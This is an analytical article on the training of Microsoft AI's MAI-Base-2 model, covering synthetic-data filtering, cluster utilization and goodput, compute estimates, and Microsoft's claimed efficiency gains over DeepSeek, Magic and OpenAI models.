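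Other developers accept that trade-off. The American company Arcee trained its largest Trinity model on 17 trillion tokens of web and synthetic text. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the run finished without any spikes in the loss. Synthetic text evidently doesn't have to make training unstable, though a stable run is little evidence of how good the model is.

The ban is also hard to enforce because people publish so much AI-written text. Microsoft AI scored web pages with its own detector, checked samples by hand, and removed whole sites that had a lot of AI-generated content. An AI-written article could therefore stay in the training data if most of the site was written by humans.

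Even filtering page by page would leave many AI-written pages in the data. If 10 percent of pages are AI-written, and a detector catches 90 percent of them while wrongly flagging 2 percent of human pages, it removes 90 AI-written pages and 18 human ones from every 1,000. Of the 892 that remain, ten are AI-written, or 1.1 percent. At that rate, the 7.4 billion general English pages in the MAI-Base-1 collection would include about 83 million AI-written ones. A stricter detector would catch more but would also discard more human writing, probably starting with the plain, formulaic kind that most resembles a model's. Text that a person drafted and a model polished doesn't fit either label.

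Code is a bigger gap, because Microsoft AI describes AI detection for web pages but not for GitHub, the source of most of the code that makes up more than half of the mixture. Its GitHub filters use file names to remove files that ordinary software tools generate automatically. Code from AI assistants has no such marker, and many programmers were using these assistants by June 2025, when the GitHub data ends. "No synthetic data" therefore means that Microsoft AI did not deliberately add model-written text to the pre-training of MAI-Base-1, not that the training data contained none. The later cut-off for MAI-Base-2 brings in pages from a period when AI writing was even more common.

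## The computing cluster and how well it was used

MAI-Base-2 trained for 38 days on about 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips, according to Le Monde Informatique. IT之家 gives the same duration but only 6,000 chips. It also reports an average utilization of 21 percent and a goodput of 89 percent, two measures of how much useful work the chips did. Checking these figures against the compute the model needed clearly favours 16,000 chips.

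### Dividing the model among the chips

The simplest way to train on many chips is data parallelism. Every chip holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own part of the batch, and the chips then average their gradients so the copies stay identical. MAI-Base-2 is far too large for this. Its parameters take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, and a chip has about 0.2 terabytes of fast memory. Training also requires storing the gradients, a more precise copy of the parameters and Muon's momentum. At the usual precisions, this comes to 12 bytes per parameter in total, or 33.6 terabytes, which would fill about 170 chips without counting the memory needed to process text.

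One remedy is to give each chip a slice of every layer. Before computing a layer, the chips send each other their slices, and afterwards they discard the slices they received. This works well only over fast connections. In the cluster that Wojdyla describes, NVLink connects the chips within a rack at up to 900 gigabytes per second in each direction, while InfiniBand connects the racks at 50. A GB200 rack has 72 chips on NVLink. NVIDIA's *Mixture of Experts Powers the Most Intelligent Frontier AI Models* points out that on the older H200 systems, communication among more than eight chips had to use the slower network.

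Expert parallelism keeps each expert on a fixed chip and sends tokens to it. For MAI-Base-1, Microsoft AI used 64 chips in each rack and kept the rest as spares. Each chip held eight of each layer's 512 experts, so a rack held one full set. The cluster had 128 of these racks, each training on different text.

For MAI-Base-1, this cut the data transferred to about a thirtieth, based on the model's published dimensions. Each chip started a training step with 16,384 tokens. Collecting the weights of all the experts would have meant receiving about 1.9 terabytes on the forward pass, while sending the compressed token vectors to their experts and getting the results back took about 63 gigabytes.

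That is still a lot of traffic, and it has no fixed pattern because, according to PyTorch, any chip may have to send tokens to any other, depending on the router's choices. Including the backward pass, each chip training MAI-Base-1 had to send about 126 gigabytes per step. At full speed, this takes 0.14 seconds over NVLink but 2.5 seconds over InfiniBand, and a step lasted only about 7.4 seconds. Microsoft AI therefore kept the token exchange inside each rack and used InfiniBand mainly to combine gradients and distribute updated parameters.

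### Overloaded experts

A layer can't finish until its busiest chip does. If one chip in a rack receives 50 percent more tokens than average, the expert computation takes 50 percent longer, and the rack's utilization during that time falls by a third. The next expert layer may overload a different chip, so the delays add up.

An early version of MAI-Base-1 limited each expert to twice the average number of tokens. The software had to send and process padding wherever an expert received fewer tokens than the limit. Microsoft AI later removed the limit, which got rid of the padding. However, the chips then had to exchange token counts before they could exchange tokens, and an expert that received too many tokens could use up its chip's memory.

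Each chip reserves space for a fixed number of tokens and, if more arrive, processes them in several rounds. Memory use therefore stays the same however uneven the load is. During the backward pass, the software recalculates the experts' intermediate values so that it doesn't have to store an unpredictable amount of data. It also divides the experts on each chip into groups and fetches the tokens for one group while computing another, so most of the communication time overlaps with computation.

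Microsoft AI also found that the network's initial state caused imbalance. In a new network, attention gives all earlier tokens nearly equal weight, so the token vectors become similar and the router sends many of them to the same experts. In one test, the busiest expert received almost four times the average load. Setting the output of attention to zero at the start reduced this to about 1.6 times. Even so, MAI-Base-1 had several brief jumps in its loss early in training, mostly on code, when too many tokens went to a few experts.

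### From 24 to 35 percent

Le Monde Informatique reports that Microsoft raised the utilization of MAI-Base-2's expert layers from 24 to 35 percent by improving memory management and the distribution of work among experts. At the higher rate, the same arithmetic in those layers takes 31 percent less time.

Balancing the load speeds up training because chips spend less time idle. Memory affects speed less directly. A chip that runs short of memory has to discard intermediate values and calculate them again, or hold fewer parameters and fetch them more often. Microsoft AI ran short of memory when MAI-Base-1 grew from about 600 billion parameters to a trillion. To make the model fit, the team first had the chips discard parameters borrowed from other chips right after use and gather them again for the backward pass, but the chips then spent more time communicating than computing. The team then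 moved some intermediate values to the memory of the ordinary processors next to the chips, which freed enough room to stop discarding the parameters early.

Memory was probably tighter for MAI-Base-2. If Microsoft again spread one set of experts over 64 chips, the parameters, at two bytes each, would take up about 88 gigabytes per chip, compared with 30 for MAI-Base-1. Uneven loads also produce more intermediate data when every layer has experts.

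In the tests for MAI-Base-1, a network with experts in every layer and a shared expert took 22 percent longer than the alternating network to train to the same loss. Cutting its training time by 18 percent would have closed the gap. If utilization started at 24 percent, the improvement to 35 percent would cut the time spent on expert layers by about 31 percent. That would be enough to close the gap if those layers took up at least 57 percent of the training time. The real threshold is higher because faster expert layers would also speed up the alternating network, though by less. The improvement is therefore large enough to make Microsoft's change of layout plausible, but it doesn't prove that the new layout trains faster.

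### The extra traffic from Muon

Muon needs whole matrices, whereas AdamW works however a matrix is divided among chips. MAI-Base-1 used AdamW, but its layout can be used to estimate how much extra communication Muon would have required. Each expert existed in 128 copies, one per rack, and the chips that held them divided up the optimizer's work. The larger matrix in an expert has 31 million entries, of which each chip would update about 246,000. Under Muon, the chips would first have to reassemble the momentum matrix. If every chip received the full momentum for all the experts it held, that would add about 29 gigabytes of traffic per step at two bytes per number. Over InfiniBand at 50 gigabytes per second, the transfer would take 0.6 seconds, adding 8 percent to a 7.4-second step unless the chips could do other computation at the same time.

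A common way to limit this traffic is to assign each whole matrix to one chip, which receives the combined gradient, computes the update and sends out the new weights. AdamW already requires combining gradients and distributing new weights, so this method would add little traffic. In MAI-Base-1, each chip held eight experts in each of 39 layers, with two matrices per expert, or 624 matrices. Dividing them among the 128 chips that held the same experts would give each chip four or five. The work is hard to divide evenly, especially for attention, which has fewer matrices of different sizes. Microsoft may have used this method for MAI-Base-2, or another, such as sending the momentum with fewer digits.

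### What 21 percent utilization means

Model FLOP utilization, or MFU, is the share of the chips' peak arithmetic speed that goes into the model's own calculations:

MFU = FLOPs per step ÷ (seconds per step × number of chips × peak FLOPs per second)

For MAI-Base-1, Microsoft AI took the peak speed of each GB200 chip to be 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second, which is Nvidia's figure for ordinary (dense) matrix multiplication in 16-bit formats such as BF16. If the same peak applies to MAI-Base-2, an MFU of 21 percent means each chip did about 525 trillion useful operations per second.

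The number format affects the percentage. MAI-Base-1 used the 8-bit format FP8 for most of the multiplications in the forward pass and half of those in the backward pass. GB200 chips can do FP8 arithmetic twice as fast as BF16. With two-thirds of the work in FP8 and one-third in BF16, a perfect run would reach 150 percent on Microsoft's scale, so 21 percent would be only 14 percent of the chips' theoretical maximum.

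MFU leaves out repeated work. If the chips recalculated the whole forward pass during the backward pass to save memory, they would do a third more arithmetic than MFU counts, and a reported 21 percent would mean they were running at 28 percent of their peak speed. Microsoft AI also gave up some speed so that two runs of MAI-Base-1 with the same software and hardware layout would produce models identical down to the last bit, which makes faults easier to find. This requirement ruled out some faster ways of adding numbers, because rounding makes the result depend on the order of addition.

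The expert layers of MAI-Base-2 reached 35 percent efficiency, so the rest of the training step must have been much less efficient. If the expert layers did half of the arithmetic, the other half would have run at only 15 percent, including the time spent on attention, the optimizer and communication between racks.

An average of 21 percent is normal for this kind of model and hardware. Wojdyla reports 21.5 percent for the 535-billion-parameter Marin model, which also trained in GB200 racks with 64 chips in use. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because Marin is less than a fifth the size of MAI-Base-2 and its team used a fixed limit on each expert's load.

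NVIDIA reports a benchmark speed of 1,037 trillion operations per second per chip for Kimi K2 with Muon, about twice Microsoft's rate. The benchmark used 256 of the newer GB300 chips and forced the tokens to spread evenly among the experts. It therefore avoided most of the difficulties of a very large cluster and the load imbalance that slows real runs.

Training can become more efficient even as MFU falls. During the development of MAI-Base-1, a set of changes that included increasing the experts per layer from 192 to 512 and doubling the number of chips lowered MFU from 22 percent to 16 percent. Later software work raised it only to 20 percent. But across the series of versions trained on GB200 chips, the compute needed to reach a given loss fell by a factor of 1.69. Adjusting for the drop in MFU from 22 to 20 percent reduces that gain to a factor of 1.54, so training accomplished about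 1.5 times as much per hour of chip time.

### Lost time

Goodput is the time a run would ideally have taken divided by the time it actually took. The MAI-Base-2 run lasted 912 hours, so a goodput of 89 percent means it lost about 100 hours, or four days.

The main run of MAI-Base-1 had a goodput of 90 percent and lost 51 hours, so it lasted about 510 hours, or 21 days. Slower-than-normal steps accounted for 18 of the lost hours. Training was stopped for another 14 hours, and the chips spent 6.5 hours repeating steps after a failure had sent them back to an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state.

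Losing only a slightly larger share of time with twice as many chips is a good result. The chips work in lockstep, so a single failure can stop all of them, and doubling their number should roughly double the failures per hour. If the chips were no more reliable than before, Microsoft must have cut the time lost per failure nearly in half.

For MAI-Base-1, the team tested every machine under load before adding it to the run, and left out racks with fewer than 64 healthy chips. It saved checkpoints often because each save paused training only briefly. The chips copied their state to ordinary memory, and a separate process wrote it to storage while training continued. Standby processes were ready to take over from failed ones.

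### The compute, calculated twice

The rule C ≈ 6ND puts the training compute of MAI-Base-2 at 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. The hardware gives a second estimate. The run lasted 38 × 86,400, or about 3.28 million, seconds. With 16,000 chips, a peak of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second and an MFU of 21 percent, the result is

16,000 × (3.28 × 10⁶) × (2.5 × 10¹⁵) × 0.21 ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs.

Multiplying by the goodput of 89 percent lowers this to 2.5 × 10²⁵, within about 2 percent of the first estimate.

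How much to correct for goodput depends on how Microsoft averaged MFU. Its MFU formula uses the duration of a training step, which excludes the hours when training was stopped, so some correction is necessary. But Microsoft AI's definition of goodput also counts slow steps as lost time, and an average MFU may already reflect those. If slow steps caused the same share of the lost time as they did for MAI-Base-1, the best estimate would be about 2.6 × 10²⁵.

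With 6,000 chips, the hardware estimate would be only 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOPs after accounting for goodput, or 1.0 × 10²⁵ before. Those chips would have needed an MFU of about 55 percent to train the model in 38 days at 89 percent goodput. The 6,000 figure is therefore almost certainly wrong, most likely because the first digit of 16,000 was left out.

The calculation also supports the assumed peak speed. If Microsoft had measured MFU against the FP8 peak, the hardware estimate would double to about 4.9 × 10²⁵, far more than training the model required. The estimate would also double if each "GB200" in the count were a full GB200 module, which contains two of the chips. Rounding matters much less, since the estimate rises by only 2.4 percent if "16,000" stands for 16,384, exactly twice the number used for MAI-Base-1.

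The same method works for MAI-Base-1:

| | MAI-Base-1, main run | MAI-Base-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 8,192 | about 16,000 |
| Duration | about 21 days | 38 days |
| Chip-hours | 4.2 million | 14.6 million |
| MFU | about 20% | 21% |
| Goodput | 90% | 89% |
| Compute from model and data | 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOPs | 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOPs |
| Compute from hardware, with goodput | 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOPs | 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOPs |

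For MAI-Base-1, the hardware-based estimate is about 8 percent higher than the model-based one. Attention probably explains most or all of the difference, since Microsoft AI's MFU includes the work of comparing tokens with one another and the rule of six operations per parameter omits it. At the training length of 16,384 tokens, this work adds about 8 percent. A similar addition would bring the model-based estimate for MAI-Base-2 to 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOPs.

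All these estimates use Microsoft's figures, so their agreement shows that the figures are consistent with each other but can't confirm them independently. A total between 2.4 and 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs fits everything reported about the run except the count of 6,000 chips.

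## The claimed savings in compute against open-weight models

Microsoft claims that MAI-Base-2 needs 4.2 to 12.3 times fewer FLOPs than DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base for comparable results, depending on the test, and that it is 6.3 to 12.7 times as compute-efficient as MAI-Base-1, according to Le Monde Informatique. Microsoft also claims that the finished model beats every open-weight model the company tested, but this is weak evidence of efficiency because such a lead can come from more compute as well as from a better recipe.

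DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, the base version of the Chinese company DeepSeek's larger V4 model, has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek V4*, describes training on more than 32 trillion tokens with the Muon optimizer. Muon may explain part of Microsoft's gain over MAI-Base-1, which used AdamW, but not its lead over DeepSeek, which also used Muon.

### How to calculate the ratio

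Microsoft can download DeepSeek's finished model but not its training data, so it can't build a scaling ladder for DeepSeek's recipe. A developer in this position can still compare the finished model with a curve for its own recipe:

1. It scores the rival model on held-out text, in bits per byte.
2. It trains models of several sizes with its own recipe, scores them on the same text, and fits a curve of loss against compute.
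3. It finds the compute at which the curve reaches the rival's score.
4. It divides the rival's training compute by that number.

The result is an efficiency gain like those on the scaling ladder, except that a single model stands in for the reference recipe.

Magic, the coding-agent company, used this method in September 2026 and published the results. The table gives bits per byte, where lower is better. The figures in brackets show how many times less compute Magic says its own recipe needs for the same score.

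| Model | Training compute (FLOPs) | Private code | Research papers | Worked mathematics solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 0.206 (29) | 0.415 (24) | 0.710 (72) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 0.202 (48) | 0.404 (45) | 0.678 (127) |
| Kimi K2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 0.205 (31) | 0.421 (41) | 0.695 (58) |
| Nvidia Nemotron 3 Ultra | 6.6 × 10²⁴ | 0.203 (47) | 0.406 (35) | 0.619 (15) |
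| Magic, second-largest run | 1.6 × 10²³ | 0.202 | 0.407 | 0.647 |
| Magic, largest run | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 0.194 | 0.383 | 0.587 |

On research papers, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.404, while Magic's second-largest run scored 0.407 and its largest scored 0.383. A straight line between Magic's two results, on logarithmic scales, reaches 0.404 at about 2.1 × 10²³ FLOPs. DeepSeek's 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOPs is about 46 times that, and Magic's fitted curve gives a ratio of 45.

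The press accounts give the two ends of Microsoft's range but not the scores behind them. In June, Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* compared MAI-Base-1 with other base models in bits per byte on held-out text covering code, question answering, STEM and mathematics. The range for MAI-Base-2 probably comes from similar tests, but it is unclear which test produced the 4.2 and which the 12.3.

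### Why the finished run was not cheaper

Suleyman told staff that the new model needed only a twelfth of DeepSeek's computation, according to 凤凰网, citing Business Insider. He did not name the DeepSeek model. A twelfth corresponds to the largest saving in Microsoft's claimed range. Training MAI-Base-2 used more than a twelfth of the compute used to train DeepSeek's model, although the figure is easily misread as the ratio between the two.

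Magic counted DeepSeek V4 Pro's active parameters from the downloaded files, leaving out the token vectors and the extra parts that predict several tokens ahead. It found 48.85 billion. With the 33 trillion training tokens that DeepSeek reports, the usual rule gives

6 × (48.85 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOPs.

The same rule gives 2.4 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations for MAI-Base-2, about 2.5 times DeepSeek's compute. With a twelfth of DeepSeek's compute, Microsoft could have trained MAI-Base-2 on only 1.7 trillion tokens instead of 50 trillion, and its cluster would have finished in about 31 hours instead of 38 days.

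Microsoft's ratios describe an earlier point on its curve, where a model built by the new recipe would only just match the older one:

| Reference model | Its training compute (FLOPs) | Claimed ratio | Compute for the same score with the new recipe (FLOPs) | Share of MAI-Base-2's run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.2 to 12.3 | 0.8 to 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 3% to 10% |
| MAI-Base-1 (main run) | 6.2 × 10²⁴ | 6.3 to 12.7 | 0.5 to 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 2% to 4% |

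Microsoft used far more compute than it needed to match DeepSeek because it wanted a better model. The compute levels needed to match DeepSeek are well below that of the finished run, so the company could have found them by interpolating between models it had trained.

The ratio can also be calculated by estimating how much compute DeepSeek's recipe would need to reach MAI-Base-2's final score. It would need 4.2 to 12.3 times MAI-Base-2's compute, or 1.0 to 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. This estimate is much less certain, because it extends DeepSeek's curve to at least ten times the compute of DeepSeek's largest V4 model. Magic similarly estimates that DeepSeek's recipe would need over $100 million to match a model that cost Magic about $4 million, but notes that the estimate does not account for whether enough data exists.

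The finished MAI-Base-2 had an advantage in compute on top of any advantage in efficiency. If loss falls with compute at an exponent of 0.05, as in the invented example for the scaling ladder, 2.5 times the compute lowers loss by about 4 percent with no improvement in the recipe. A win over DeepSeek on held-out text was therefore to be expected. The significance of the wins over Kimi, Qwen and MiMo models depends on which versions Microsoft tested. Magic cites published figures that put Kimi K3 at 2.5 times the compute efficiency of Kimi K2, which makes K3 considerably harder to beat than K2.

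The FLOP count for the final training run excludes the experiments that produced the recipe and the cost of using the model. MAI-Base-2 does about 1.6 times as much arithmetic per token as DeepSeek V4 Pro because it has 80 billion active parameters to DeepSeek's 49 billion. Customers would pay for the extra arithmetic with every answer, however efficient the training was.

### The effect of training for longer

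Part of the claimed saving could come from how long DeepSeek trained its model. DeepSeek trained V4 Pro on about 675 tokens per active parameter, close to MAI-Base-2's 625 and well above the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a given amount of compute. Microsoft AI ran most of its design tests for MAI-Base-1 near that ratio. If the team also drew the curve for MAI-Base-2 from small models trained near that ratio, it compared them with a DeepSeek model trained far above it.

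A rough calculation suggests that this matters, though not enough to account for the whole claim. Suppose that the part of the loss that training can remove has two equal halves at the best ratio, one that shrinks with more parameters and one that shrinks with more tokens, each with an exponent a. A model trained at x times the best ratio then needs more compute by a factor of

[(x^(a/2) + x^(−a/2)) ÷ 2]^(2/a).

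If a is 0.35 and the best ratio is 100, x is 6.75 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and the factor is about 1.4. Removing this factor would reduce Microsoft's range from 4.2–12.3 to about 3.1–9.0. Microsoft would not need the correction if it had trained its smaller models for as long, relative to their size, as the final one.

### Better data or a closer match to the test

The researcher Elie Bakouch has raised a more serious objection. In a comparison like Microsoft's, it is hard to tell better data from a mixture fitted to the test sets, because both lower the loss on those sets.

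The calculated saving in compute depends partly on how closely the training text resembles the test text. If two developers used the same network, the same optimizer and equally clean text, but one trained on 55 percent code and the other on 25 percent, the first developer's model would have the lower loss on a test made of code, and its recipe would appear to save compute. On a test made of history books, the second developer's recipe would appear to save compute, though neither developer has found better data. The calculation also magnifies small differences. With an exponent of 0.05, a loss 5 percent lower because of this resemblance would count as a 2.8-fold saving.

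The objection is relevant because Microsoft AI chose MAI-Base-1's mixture partly based on loss on private held-out sets. If the company used the same sets to compare MAI-Base-2 with DeepSeek's model, some of MAI-Base-2's measured advantage probably comes from that tuning.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, avoided this measure for the same reason. They collected a public model recipe and a public body of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOPs. They thought loss on a fixed text would be an unfair comparison because the training data varied, so they used ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. At the largest size, better data raised compute efficiency 12.0-fold over the period and better models raised it 3.7-fold.

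Together that is a 44-fold gain, with data contributing about two-thirds of it on a logarithmic scale. If the same split applied to Microsoft's gain over MAI-Base-1, data would account for a factor of 3.3 to 5.3 and everything else for 1.9 to 2.4. The real split could be quite different, because MAI-Base-2 used over two million times the compute of the largest models in the experiment, and Microsoft changed its optimizer and its network at the same time as its data. Microsoft credits data for part of the result, but the account in IT之家 includes no figure for data's share.

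The difficulty Bakouch raised also applies to benchmarks, because a developer can fit a data mixture to multiple-choice exams as easily as to held-out text. Patel and Han concede that benchmark scores are noisier than loss, which is why they trained some models more than once.

Microsoft's advantage over DeepSeek varies almost threefold between tests. A better optimizer or network usually saves a similar share of compute on every kind of text. The gain from adding experts to MAI-Base-1, for example, differed little between categories. This is indirect evidence that much of the variation comes from differences in data, which are the most likely reason for it. The data could differ in quality or only in emphasis. A low ratio might also come from a subject that DeepSeek covered well, so even the 4.2 isn't a safe estimate of Microsoft's gain from everything except data.

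Choosing a training mixture for a purpose is reasonable. A company that wants to sell a coding assistant should train on a lot of code, and a saving on code is a real saving for that company. But a ratio measured on the developer's preferred subjects does not show how efficient the recipe is in general.

### Magic's fiftyfold claim

Magic says it matched DeepSeek V4 Pro with about one-fiftieth of the FLOPs, for roughly $0.5 million on GB200 chips. Taken at face value, this would make Magic's recipe 4 to 12 times as efficient as Microsoft's, although Magic describes itself as probably the smallest team training trillion-parameter models.

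It is possible that Magic's recipe is better. The company attributes its progress to tens of changes in the network, optimizer, training objective and data, whose effects multiplied. But the figure of 50 depends heavily on the test. When Magic divided its research papers by subject, the ratio against DeepSeek V4 Pro came out as follows:

| Subject of the papers | Magic's claimed saving over DeepSeek V4 Pro |
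|---|---|
| Computer science | 120-fold |
| Engineering | 48-fold |
| Physics | 29-fold |
| Mathematics | 21-fold |

The same models produced all four results. Magic wants to build agents for programming and AI research, and it gives low priority to subjects such as local news, sport and facts about well-known people. A data mixture for that purpose would be expected to do best on computer science. The sixfold spread between subjects is about as large as the gap between Magic's headline figure and the middle of Microsoft's range.

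Magic's lowest ratio in the table, 21, is higher than Microsoft's highest, 12.3. This is modest evidence in Magic's favour, but the two companies scored DeepSeek's model on different private texts, so dividing one company's ratio by the other's does not rank them reliably.

The savings also depend on the model chosen for comparison. On its three main tests, Magic's compute savings are 45-fold to 127-fold against DeepSeek V4 Pro, but only 24-fold to 72-fold against V4 Flash, the smaller model from the same family.

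The results for Nemotron 3 Ultra vary even more. On private code, Magic claims almost the same saving over Nemotron (47-fold) as over DeepSeek V4 Pro (48-fold), so the two recipes look about equally efficient. On worked mathematics solutions, it claims a 15-fold saving over Nemotron and a 127-fold saving over DeepSeek, which makes Nvidia's recipe look 8.5 times as efficient as DeepSeek's. This advantage is well within the range Microsoft claims for MAI-Base-2 over DeepSeek, yet it disappears on code.

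The way the mathematics test was made may help to explain this. Magic had Kimi K3 write solutions to private problems and kept those with correct answers. The tested models therefore had to predict Kimi K3's prose, which probably favours those trained on model-written mathematics. Microsoft kept such text out of MAI-Base-1's pre-training, and a model trained under the same policy could do badly on the test without being bad at mathematics.

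Small measurement errors can greatly change the claimed saving, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. If DeepSeek V4 Pro's true score on private code were 0.198 instead of 0.202, a difference of 2 percent, the saving would drop from 48-fold to between 15-fold and 20-fold. Faulty software can easily cause an error of that size. Magic ran the open models on two common inference programs and two types of chip, and found problems in some configurations. It then asked Fireworks, a company that runs models for customers, to check the scores on its own software. Microsoft's comparison needs the same care, since any error that worsens DeepSeek's score would make MAI-Base-2's recipe look more efficient.

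Magic does have evidence that its low loss isn't due only to training text that resembles the test text. Its largest model scored above 90 percent on the 2026 AIME after reinforcement learning on mathematics with about 0.2 percent as much compute as pre-training. Because Magic found signs that some other companies' models had already seen AIME questions, it made its main comparison on 400 private competition problems. A model that had learned only the style of mathematical writing would be unlikely to improve so quickly. The result is much weaker evidence about code, and it provides no evidence about the subjects Magic neglects.

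### What an independent test would need

An outside tester would first need text that neither developer had used to choose its training data. Ideally, all of it would date from after every model's knowledge cutoff, which is March 2026 for MAI-Base-2. A newer model would still have some advantage because it would know more about the programming tools and events that recent text mentions. The tester could limit this advantage by including material that depends less on recent knowledge, such as unpublished mathematics or old letters that nobody had digitised.

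The tester should also prepare the text with software that none of the developers used. Magic did this because a model can learn the quirks of the program that extracted its training text from web pages and PDFs. Magic also removed test documents that shared a 96-character passage with its own training data. It could not do the same for DeepSeek or Nvidia because it does not have their data, but any overlap with that data would have helped its rivals. Rewording the documents is another, imperfect precaution. Magic had another company's model rewrite the texts for its knowledge tests, but Nemotron still predicted specific numbers from some medical sources so well that Magic suspected memorisation.

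The subjects and their weights should be public before anyone sees a score. Otherwise each developer can point to the average that suits it.

To rank the finished models, the tester would need only MAI-Base-2, or Microsoft's agreement to score the text under supervision. The claimed ratio depends on the shape of Microsoft's curve, so checking it would also require several smaller models built by the same recipe, each trained to the end of its learning-rate schedule, and records of the compute each one used.

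Separating the effect of the data from that of the rest of the recipe calls for an exchange like the one Patel and Han carried out. Microsoft would train its own network and an open one, such as Marin's, separately on its own data and on public data. If Microsoft's data helped both networks on subjects that nobody had tuned for, that would be good evidence that the data is better. If it helped only on the kinds of text in Microsoft's held-out sets, Bakouch's suspicion would look justified. On the four smallest rungs of the MAI-Base-1 ladder, all four combinations together would take less than half a percent of the compute of that model's main run, and Microsoft could publish the results without releasing any of its data.

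## The comparison with OpenAI's models

OpenAI does not release its base models, so outsiders cannot measure their loss as they can with open-weight models. Microsoft can find out more about them than other companies because it has a stake in OpenAI and rights to its models. Suleyman has compared MAI-Base-2 with OpenAI's models twice, in remarks to staff in October and in a public post in November.

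### The claim to staff

On 15 October, Suleyman claimed that MAI-Base-2 was better than the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol and had used a quarter of the compute. The claim became public through a Business Insider report, which 凤凰网 relayed. GPT-5.6 Sol was the flagship of three models described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026). Sol's base model was code-named Spud.

Microsoft had tested its model against several of OpenAI's, including Spud, and Suleyman said Microsoft's model did better at recognising and predicting patterns in information. That sounds like a comparison of loss on held-out text. He described the comparison as private and confidential, and said it drew on technical information Microsoft had about OpenAI's models.

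Outsiders could not check the comparison with OpenAI's models. Ehsan (2026) points out in *Microsoft’s AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI’s* that Microsoft's announcement included no public benchmarks and that the comparison came only from Suleyman's reported remarks. Microsoft declined to comment on the remarks, and OpenAI did not respond.

Suleyman's figure of a quarter compares the compute of the two finished training runs, unlike Microsoft's ratio for DeepSeek. MAI-Base-2 took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, so his claim implies that Spud took about 10²⁶.

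Spud was also no longer OpenAI's best base model. By October the company had launched a stronger model, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the improvement partly to advances in pre-training. Even if Suleyman was right, Microsoft had overtaken only the base model of OpenAI's July flagship.

### The score on OpenAI's code

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of the company's base models on its own test text. *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the reply Suleyman posted on X the same day. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft reported that MAI-Base-2 had a log-perplexity of 0.819 on the same text, "in the same ballpark" as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. MAI-Base-1 scored 0.878.

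The two statements differ in more than tone:

| | October, to staff | November, in public |
|---|---|---|
| Result against GPT-5.6 Sol's base model | better | "in the same ballpark" |
| Test text | undisclosed | OpenAI's internal code |
| Score for MAI-Base-2 | none published | 0.819 |
| Compute | a quarter of OpenAI's | not part of the comparison |

Both could be true, because the ranking of two similar models can depend on the text used to test them. If the October tests used Microsoft's own held-out sets, MAI-Base-2 had an advantage, since Microsoft AI had used such sets to choose the training data for the model's predecessor. OpenAI's models probably have the advantage on OpenAI's code. OpenAI has used internal code as its test since GPT-3.5, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), so for years it may have favored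 changes to its models that improved their results on that code.

OpenAI's staff had praised this test before. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on a discussion among them, quotes one as calling the internal codebase their best held-out text because they know it isn't public. They even joked that a model "is its monorepo loss". (A monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code.)

Microsoft's and OpenAI's scores can be compared directly, without converting them to bits per byte, because both companies measured loss on the same text and, according to Suleyman, with the same tokenizer. But the comparison covers only code. Code made up 55 percent of MAI-Base-1's training data, and if MAI-Base-2's mixture is similar, it should do best on code.

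### What 0.819 means

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, notes that OpenAI's log-perplexity is the usual loss, in natural logarithms. Perplexity itself is therefore

e^0.819 ≈ 2.27,

which means that the model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.27 equally likely tokens. The typical probability it gives to the right token is

e^(−0.819) ≈ 0.44, or 44 percent.

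This is a geometric average. Much of a program, such as a closing bracket, is nearly certain, while a new variable name may be very hard to guess.

The press has reported few of OpenAI's exact values. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists the values for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a newer model that began to produce major results in mathematics. The Rupture Brief gives the value for GPT-4o.

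| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 2.47 | 40% |
| MAI-Base-1 | 0.878 | 2.41 | 42% |
| MAI-Base-2 | 0.819 | 2.27 | 44% |
| OpenAI model with major mathematics results | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |

Over 100 tokens of code, MAI-Base-2 gives the true text about 365 times the probability that MAI-Base-1 does, although the difference between the two models looks small. MAI-Base-2 trails OpenAI's 0.76 model by the same margin that it leads MAI-Base-1.

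The two Microsoft scores also allow a rough check of the company's claim that its new recipe is 6.3 to 12.7 times as efficient as the old one. Loss fell by 6.7 percent from the old model to the new one. In Magic's published results for its own models, ten times the compute lowered loss on private code by 4 percent. At that rate, a 6.7 percent drop would take about 50 times the compute. Microsoft used about 3.9 times as much for the new model as for the old one's main run, so the recipe would account for the remaining factor of about 13. This estimate, based on text that Microsoft did not choose, is just above the top of the claimed range.

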